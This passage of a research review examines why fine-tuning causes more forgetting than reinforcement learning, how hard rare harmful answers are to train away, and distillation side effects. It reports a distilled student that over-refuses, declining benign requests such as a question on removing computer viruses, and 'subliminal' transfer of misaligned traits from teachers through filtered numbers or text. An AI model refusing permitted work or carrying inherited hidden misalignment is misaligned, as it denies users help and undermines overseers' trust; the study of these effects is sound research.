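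Both groups concluded that GRPO causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty and saw similar results, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, and it forgot about as little as with GRPO. When they trained on other models' text and penalized wrong answers, forgetting was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

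### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model forgets less when its answers on the new task stay close to those of the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Many tasks have several correct answers, and a policy gradient tends to reinforce the ones the model is already likely to give, while a teacher may be more likely to give others.

In the four-token example, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4.9% and 0.1%. Suppose A is wrong and the other three are right. The closest distribution that is always right drops A and rescales the rest, giving B 83%, C 16% and D 0.3%. Its KL from the starting model is 1.2. A model that copies a teacher that always writes D is also always right, but its KL is 6.9.

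Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient converges to the closest correct solution, but only if each update fits a reweighted version of the model's distribution almost exactly, which ordinary gradient steps don't do. In the example, the average policy gradient raises each correct token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the ratio of B's probability to C's grows. With small steps, when the model reaches 99% accuracy, B has 97% of the probability and C has 1.6%, and B's share is still growing. The KL is then about 1.3, still much closer to 1.2 than to 6.9. So the policy gradient favours nearby solutions here, although it doesn't find the closest one and loses some coverage.

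To test whether distance from the starting model explains forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the right parity, so there were many correct solutions. They measured forgetting on a set of clothing images that the network had learned earlier. Across all the training methods, KL from the starting model predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

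Fine-tuning the network on labels drawn from the correct distribution closest to the starting model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though the labels came from a fixed distribution rather than from the network being trained. So training on a model's own samples isn't necessary for low forgetting if the target is close enough to the starting model.

But a close target doesn't always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own initial answers, keeping only the correct ones, which on average gives the same kind of closest target. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct this way on MMLU, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when they trained it on the larger model's answers and 0.3 points with GRPO.

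The model must have overshot its target, because its KL from the starting model reached 39, compared with 4 for GRPO. It had trained for two epochs on at most five answers per prompt, at a fairly high learning rate. When Chen and colleagues instead generated new answers at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent in the Qwen models they tested.

KL was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of the internal components that models use for each task, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills than a fine-tuned one despite a larger KL.

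Chen and colleagues explain their results with a simulation in which the model's distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training with reverse KL, which they use to represent reinforcement learning, moved the new-task peak to its new position and left the old-knowledge peak almost unchanged. Training with forward KL, which represents fine-tuning, also took probability from the old-knowledge peak and reduced its overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

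However, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that forward KL was fitted only to data from the new task, while the target for reverse KL also included the old behaviour. If forward KL had used the full target, three quarters of its data would have come from the old bump. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of the KL's direction from the benefit of including old behaviour in the target. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from the model's starting point.

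### Changing only who writes the text

The distillation experiments described earlier allow a cleaner test because the teacher can stay the same whether the student or the teacher writes the text. In these experiments, Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting as the change in the students' average score on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training task.

| | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
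|---|---|---|
| Change in average score on other tasks | At most 1.3 points | Down 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Share of weights left almost unchanged | 85.3–89.6% | 51.9–60.0% |

Each range covers both KL directions and both sources of text, so these choices mattered much less than the learning rate. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on teacher-written text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. Qwen students at the higher learning rate generally forgot more as the text became more typical of the student, the opposite of what we would expect if training on a model's own samples reduced forgetting.

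With forward KL, students reached similar accuracy on the new task at either learning rate, so learning it did not require the extra forgetting. The main pattern also held without gradient clipping, with one sampled token per position instead of the full vocabulary, and in single runs on longer mathematical solutions.

The Adam optimiser may explain why the learning rate matters so much. Adam rescales the gradients, so larger gradients don't necessarily move the weights further. The learning rate then largely determines how far the weights can move in a given number of steps, including in directions that don't help with the new task.

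The source of the text did matter for learning the new task with reverse KL. At the lower learning rate, students trained with forward KL scored 67.0% on medical questions when trained on their own text and 68.2% when trained on the teacher's. With reverse KL, they scored 69.3% when trained on their own text but only 5.7% when trained on the teacher's, although the 5.7% result varied widely between runs.

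### Do sparse updates protect old skills?

Piskorz and colleagues found that the share of weights left unchanged by training depended mainly on the learning rate, as the table shows. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than one millionth. At the same learning rate and KL direction, training on teacher-written text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on student-written text. They were testing a possible explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less, based on other researchers' reports that it changes only a small share of a model's weights.

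Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates in their own experiments to rounding. They had trained in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, for example, bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases an update of 0.00001 but not one of 0.00005. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same.

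Rounding may also explain the effect of the learning rate in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments. When they lowered the threshold from one millionth to a hundred-millionth, the results barely changed, which suggests that most of the weights whose change fell below the original threshold hadn't changed at all. Either way, sparse updates are poor evidence that training has preserved old skills, since changing a single weight in the one-weight example ruined the answer to another prompt.

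### Side effects of training on the student's own text

A student's own samples can get much worse during training, and the loss may not show it. When Piskorz and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own text with forward KL, the loss became small between steps 10 and 20 while the student was writing nearly random tokens.

Forward KL equals the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy. If the cross-entropy is 11.2 and the teacher's entropy is 11.0, the forward KL is 0.2. An entropy that high means the teacher's distribution is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. Once the student's text had turned into gibberish, the teacher couldn't predict the next token either, so the two models' distributions were similar and the gradient was weak.

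The students did recover, and the useful signal came from the early positions, where their text still made sense. As they improved there, the readable part of their responses grew longer, and the teacher's signal became useful at later positions too. By step 50, the students averaged 37% on science questions and 56% on medical ones, and had lost only about a point on unrelated tasks.

These scores came from sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, whereas training used a temperature of 1. The science model's accuracy held at sampling temperatures up to 0.7 but fell sharply at 1. Like the loss, a low-temperature benchmark can therefore fail to reveal serious damage to a model's distribution.

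In another experiment, training on the student's own text did prevent a side effect. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason only in Spanish and used it to train English-speaking students on science questions. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text largely kept answering in English. Those trained with forward KL, or with reverse KL on the teacher's text, switched almost completely to Spanish.

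Piskorz and colleagues suggest that after an English prefix, the teacher still gives English continuations some probability. Reverse KL then barely raises the Spanish tokens, while forward KL does raise them. Text written by the teacher also trains the student to continue in Spanish. The student kept its English only when it wrote the prefixes and its own probabilities weighted the tokens. But the same weighting also slowed students that needed to learn new programming names, so it holds back wanted changes as well as unwanted ones.

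Training on student-written text also had a benefit unrelated to forgetting. Students trained on three-number Countdown puzzles did better on harder four-number puzzles if they had trained on their own text, whichever KL they used. This advantage didn't reliably last after reinforcement learning on the harder puzzles.

### Do the studies conflict?

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they compare different things. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. compare learning from a reward with learning from another model's text, which changes several things at once, including how far the target is from the model's usual behaviour. Piskorz et al. change only the source of the text.

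The learning rate accounts for at least some of the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, retested the case with the largest drop in the table above, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With settings that were, as far as they could tell, close to the original ones, fine-tuning again caused heavy forgetting and GRPO didn't. With different settings, fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks.

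Their general recipe is a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way on tool use scored 9.3 points higher on old skills than with more aggressive settings, and 1 point lower on the new task, which is about one of the 97 test questions. Choosing settings by the new task alone would therefore have meant picking the model that forgot more.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate too, for models trained on their own initial answers. It reduced forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, so the model took more steps on the same data, which may be why they got a better result.

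With Adam, fine-tuning will probably move the weights further than reinforcement learning at the same learning rate, because its updates tend to point in a consistent direction, while the noisy updates of reinforcement learning partly cancel out. Using the same learning rate for both methods therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. Tuning each method separately and comparing models that have learned the new task equally well is more informative.

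Tuning the learning rate may not close the whole gap in forgetting between fine-tuning and GRPO. Piskorz and colleagues saw almost no forgetting when fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00001. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of rates starting at that value, and their fine-tuned models still forgot more than those trained with GRPO. Their fine-tuning text came from models very different from the student, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, whereas Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the student's own family.

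Other studies suggest that this distance matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on two models fine-tuned on text from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma-family model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen-family model. On a science test outside its training data, the Qwen-family model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each method and still found less forgetting when the training text was closer to what the model would write itself.

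But distance can't be the full explanation. Piskorz and colleagues also used teachers that differed considerably from the students. At the start of training, the teachers assigned the tokens in student-written text an average probability of about 20%, while the students assigned them about 80%. Even so, training on the teachers' text caused no more forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation on the student's own text. It avoided forgetting over a wider range of settings than fine-tuning did, but some settings still caused severe forgetting. So training on a model's own samples may mainly make it easier to find settings that work.

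A decisive experiment would compare training on student-written text with training on teacher-written text, using one teacher close to the student and one far from it. The close teacher could be a copy of the student after reinforcement learning. The distant teacher could be another copy fine-tuned on text from a different developer's model. Because it is a copy, it would still share the student's vocabulary. Each comparison would keep the KL direction fixed and use the best learning rate and batch size for each method. Researchers would then compare the old skills of students that had learned the new task equally well.

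If training on its own samples protects a model's old skills, students that write their own text should forget less, especially with the distant teacher. If the target matters instead, forgetting should depend on the teacher and hardly at all on who writes the text. Piskorz and colleagues come closest to this design, but they used small students and only two learning rates in their main comparison. Joshi and colleagues tuned each method more carefully, but switching from fine-tuning to self-distillation changed both the teacher's probabilities and who wrote the text.

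## What does this mean for training a model to avoid harmful outputs?

Penalties work poorly against rare harmful responses because training scores only the responses it samples, and it seldom samples rare ones. Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully once in 100,000 samples. The chance that none of 10,000 rollouts contains the harmful answer is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. In that case, the answer gets no direct penalty. If users later send the same request a million times, the model will answer harmfully about ten times, unless something else in training has made that answer rarer.

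### How many requests have a rare harmful answer?

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. For each request, they compared a single answer, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 random samples. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

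| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one attempt | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo-3-7B's figure is low, so the judge must have wrongly flagged its answers less often than that, but the judge's error rate could differ between models.

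Small tests can still give some warning of rare bad answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probability of a bad answer to any single request in a set grows predictably with the size of the set. They used this to forecast behaviour on up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

### Lowering a probability that is already low

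Penalties also get weaker as they succeed. Treat each complete response as one option with its own logit, and let the harmful response have probability $p$ and reward −1, while every other response earns 0. By the formula for the expected policy gradient, each sample lowers the harmful response's logit by about $\eta p$ on average. If the model spreads the rest of its probability over many responses, then after $n$ samples

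$$\frac{1}{p_n} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + \eta n$$

With a step size of 0.01, reducing the probability of a harmful output from one in 100,000 to one in a million takes about 90 million samples. Reducing it by another factor of ten takes about 900 million more.

This problem remains when the model learns from a teacher. Suppose the student gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of one in 100,000 and the teacher gives it one in a billion. In a step of size 1, forward KL lowers the token's logit by 0.00001, the same as the average penalty, and reverse KL lowers it by 0.00009. Forward KL has an advantage with rare tokens only when the teacher gives them a high probability.

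Fine-tuning on written refusals has the same weakness if the model already refuses almost every time. To make a rare harmful answer much rarer, training therefore has to include prefixes that the model often continues with harmful text, or rely on shared weights to carry over what the model learns from other prefixes.

### Where a stronger push could come from

One option is to reword the prompt so that the model samples harmful answers more often. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a new wording raises it from one in 100,000 to one in 100, then 10,000 rollouts contain about 100 harmful answers to penalise. The training would still have to generalise to the original wording through the model's shared weights. Angell and colleagues didn't train on the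 reworded requests, so their results don't show whether it would.

They also made unsafe copies of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. Sampling from these copies let them estimate the probability of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Training could penalise harmful answers sampled from the copies, but a correct policy gradient would multiply each penalty by the original model's probability for that answer divided by the copy's. This ratio is tiny for a rare answer, so the average update is as small as before, though less noisy. Leaving out the ratio makes the update much larger, but it is then no longer the policy gradient on the model's own samples.

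Written examples can put the model at a prefix it would rarely reach. An example could start with the first sentence of a harmful answer, then break off and refuse. After that sentence, the model may be quite likely to continue harmfully, so the direct gradient is large.

The best evidence that shared weights can help comes from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). Models fine-tuned on bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice, started giving bad answers to other kinds too. Fine-tuning these models on good answers, again to one kind of request, in most cases brought the rate of bad answers close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. This happened even when the good answers involved a different task from the bad ones. Training with a well-behaved teacher also brought the models close to their original behaviour,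 whether the student or the teacher wrote the text.

Bad answers were common in these models before the repair, however. The models had also been through extensive safety training before Askin and colleagues undid it, which may have made safe behavior easier to restore. Testing on 240 prompts can't distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000 without many samples per prompt. None of these experiments tracks a harmful answer that starts training with a probability of one in 100,000, so they don't show how much any of the methods would lower that probability.

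### When a student learns to refuse everything

A model that refuses every request avoids harmful answers but is useless. Strauss and colleagues tested how distillation affects the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones, using 6,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half were harmful and half benign, and half of each kind had adversarial wording. They dropped 33 prompts for length. Each prompt told the model to refuse if it considered the request unsafe. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B.

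The comparison was between sequence-level reverse KL and three token-level losses: forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. All were computed at prefixes the student wrote. The sequence-level loss gives a policy gradient on the student's own samples. It credits each token with the rewards of later tokens as well as its own, while the token-level losses leave out later rewards.

The sequence-level student ended up refusing nearly all requests, both benign and harmful, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of the benign ones (35 of 200, with one answer per request). Its overall accuracy fell, because a model that refuses everything handles exactly half of these prompts correctly. All three token-level losses moved the student towards the teacher, so it refused fewer benign requests and more harmful ones.

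The cause is the future agreement bias described earlier, which favours tokens after which the student's and teacher's predictions are already similar. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the predictions differ little once a refusal has begun. A helpful answer is longer and can continue in many ways. For example, if the reverse KL between the models averages 0.1 per token, it totals 1 over a 10-token refusal and 20 over a 200-token answer.

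Sequence-level training acts as if the teacher's probability for each opening were multiplied by $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is this total. This turns a teacher that refuses 17.5% of the time into one with odds of about 38 million to one in favor of refusing. A difference of only 1.6 between the two totals would make refusing the more likely choice.

A student that mostly refuses trains on few of the helpful answers that would make the bias fade. A small student may also never match the teacher closely enough for the bias to fade. Even a disagreement of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token answer.

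Strauss and colleagues found the same over-refusal with a Gemma-3 student and teacher. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering delayed the over-refusal but did not prevent it. In one example, the student reasoned that a question about how to exterminate computer viruses was safe, then refused to answer it.

Training on the student's own samples didn't prevent side effects here. But the result doesn't show that policy gradients always cause over-refusal, since the reward came from a teacher's probabilities. A reward for helpful answers to benign requests would counteract over-refusal. The bias can also be useful. On arithmetic problems, it led a student to use a calculator that its teacher seldom used, and the student got more answers right than it did with token-level losses.

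### What else a teacher passes on

Token-level matching avoids this bias, but a student that matches its teacher can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it, as Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the basic procedure, as described by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of numbers. A filter discards any response that contains anything but numbers, and the student fine-tunes on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also found that students could inherit harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher through filtered numbers, code or reasoning.

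In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues' theory covers a single gradient step from that shared start. The reason is easiest to see with a teacher whose weights differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$. Let $\delta_c(v)$ be the resulting difference between their logits for token $v$ at prefix $c$, with average $\bar\delta_c$ over the student's distribution. To first order, forward and reverse KL then give the same update to each logit, $\eta\, s(v)(\delta_c(v) - \bar\delta_c)$. Passing these updates back to the weights gives a change $\Delta_S$ that satisfies

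$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_{v \sim s}\left[\delta_c(v)\right] \geq 0$$

A variance can't be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. If the teacher's change came from a small gradient step towards loving cats, the student's step also goes in that direction or has no effect on it. This holds whoever writes the prefixes and whichever KL the loss uses. It also holds on average for sampled-token distillation. The argument doesn't establish how strong the effect is, and it applies only to small changes and models with the same starting point.

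Askin and colleagues tested this with misaligned teachers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B students on harmless requests or mathematics problems. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned. It was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training | Harmless requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
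| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Sampled-token reverse KL on student text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full-vocabulary forward KL on teacher text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The student picked up the teacher's behaviour even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher scored only the tokens the student sampled. Filtering out misaligned responses before each update removed 15–20% of the student's responses but didn't reduce the transfer. The choice of prompts mattered much more than the choice of loss.

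Full-vocabulary losses can also transfer a preference through tokens that never appear in the training text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on documents about how much people love bears. The student then continued ordinary text, with bears and related words filtered out, and learned from the teacher's probabilities. It picked up the preference with reverse KL over the full vocabulary and with forward KL over the teacher's top tokens. Filtering removed the word "bear" from the text, but the loss still included the teacher's probability for it. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from a forward KL over the top 10, the transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear.

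Later studies disagree about when traits transfer. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a fixed model. Transfer was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training.

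Tang and colleagues, however, saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. With number lists, transfer between different models was usually much weaker. With on-policy distillation it wasn't consistently weaker, and the bear preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of their detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters, so the strength of the effect in large models is uncertain.

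Avoiding distillation doesn't fully prevent one model's preferences from transferring to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train student models to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The reward for each list was its log-probability under a judge model that had been given a favourite animal. The students shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experiments. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and often the student's sampled answers didn't change. Judges from a different model family produced no detectable transfer. This reward is close to a distillation signal, so the result applies more to rewards from judge models than to rewards from programs that check answers.
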